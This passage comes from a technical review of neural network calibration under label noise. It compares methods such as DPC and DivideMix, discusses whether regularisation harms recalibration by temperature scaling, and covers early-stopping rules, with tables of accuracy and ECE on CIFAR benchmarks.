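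This change weakens the gradient on the other classes, so DPC also changes the loss. It treats $1 + e^{z_k}/\gamma$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. The average of this distribution is the formula above. The loss is the cross-entropy of this average plus a penalty on evidence for any class other than the label. DPC also selects clean examples by the margin of the recorded label's logit over the others, rather than by loss.

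In the same setting, CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, DPC's reliability diagram is much closer to the diagonal than that of DivideMix. Accuracy did not suffer. With symmetric noise it was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 76.9% | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| DPC | 96.1% | 95.2% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

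DPC was 93.8% accurate when trained on the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, compared with 92.6% for DivideMix. Without the new loss, DPC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80% label noise fell from 63.0% to 60.0%.

The explanation for DPC is less convincing than its results. The ordinary softmax can represent any list of probabilities above zero, and the networks that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images were well calibrated, so the softmax alone does not cause overconfidence. Training with the constant γ also still rewards certainty, because DPC's loss on a training example falls as the labelled class's probability approaches 1. With ten classes and γ = 1, a logit of 6.8 is enough for 99% confidence if the other logits are very negative, and Chidambaram and Ge's networks went far beyond that on CIFAR-10. DPC's better calibration may be partly due to the penalty and to better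 selection of clean examples.

Recent studies that report ECE under label noise often adjust the probabilities after training instead, as in Penso's corrected temperature scaling, *TransTS* and the LWCal method of Liu and colleagues.

### Does lower confidence make recalibration harder?

If a network will be recalibrated anyway, its overconfidence during training may not matter. Wang, Feng and Zhang argue in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that preventing it can even do harm. They trained a 32-layer ResNet with ordinary cross-entropy and with three methods that lower confidence:

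- Label smoothing softens the training labels.
- An L1 penalty discourages large logits.
- Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma$, which gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well.

The table compares ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
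| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 penalty | 90.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 87.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | L1 penalty | 63.1% | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

All three methods lowered ECE before scaling, but after scaling none did better than ordinary training on these two datasets. On newsgroup posts, the L1 penalty did slightly better, with an ECE of 2.7% compared with 3.1% for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data before scaling, which may not be the best strength with scaling. But stronger label smoothing generally gave a higher ECE even at the best possible temperature, which supports their conclusion.

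Wang and colleagues' explanation is that these methods hide which examples are difficult. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. After ordinary training, images learned early had clearly different logits from images learned late. The three methods compressed the logits into a narrow range, most of all label smoothing and the L1 penalty. Temperature scaling with a single temperature cannot restore the differences. Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that gives more weight to well-fitted examples. It made the networks more overconfident, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they were better calibrated after temperature scaling than networks trained with cross-entropy.

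Wang and Zhang (2024) extend the objection to weight decay in *Calibration Bottleneck*. When they increased weight decay for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ECE before scaling fell and then rose, while ECE after scaling kept rising. In their main comparison, also on CIFAR-100, one architecture reached 77.3% accuracy and 4.6% ECE after scaling with strong weight decay, compared with 73.8% and 2.6% with standard training.

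They trace the effect to the last few layers, which added little accuracy but discarded much information about the input. To counter this, they freeze the layers one group at a time during training, starting from the output. This gave 75.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.9% after scaling in the same comparison. Mixup's ECE there was nearly as low, at 1.2%, with 76.9% accuracy, but on SVHN it raised ECE after scaling from 0.4% to 2.0%. The harm from regularisation therefore depends on the method and the dataset.

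The main experiments in both studies use standard datasets without added label noise. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments with noisy labels, Mixup did far better than ordinary training after temperature scaling, but the fitted temperatures were too low for this result to refute the objection. It remains unclear whether a network's logits still separate easy inputs from difficult ones after the network has memorised wrong labels.

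Label noise can also lower accuracy, which recalibration cannot restore. Suppose that, with ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, one network stops early with 95% accuracy on clean labels and another memorises the noise and ends at 80%. If each gives all its predictions the same confidence, temperature scaling on clean labels can bring both to an ECE of zero. Their log losses would still be 0.31 and 0.94, if errors are spread evenly over the other classes, because scaling does not correct wrong predictions.

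When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the calibration and refinement parts of the loss were lowest at different epochs, and stopping at the lowest unscaled loss minimized neither. They propose a different stopping rule. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on held-out data and record the loss that remains after scaling. They keep the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and recalibrate that network at the end. This rule led to a lower test loss across several architectures and types of data.

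Symmetric noise in the held-out labels does not necessarily change which epoch is chosen. In the example with two networks, the scaled loss on noisy labels would be 1.07 for the network that stopped early and 1.43 for the other, so the first would still be chosen. Fitting the final temperature, however, would require clean labels or a correction such as Penso's.
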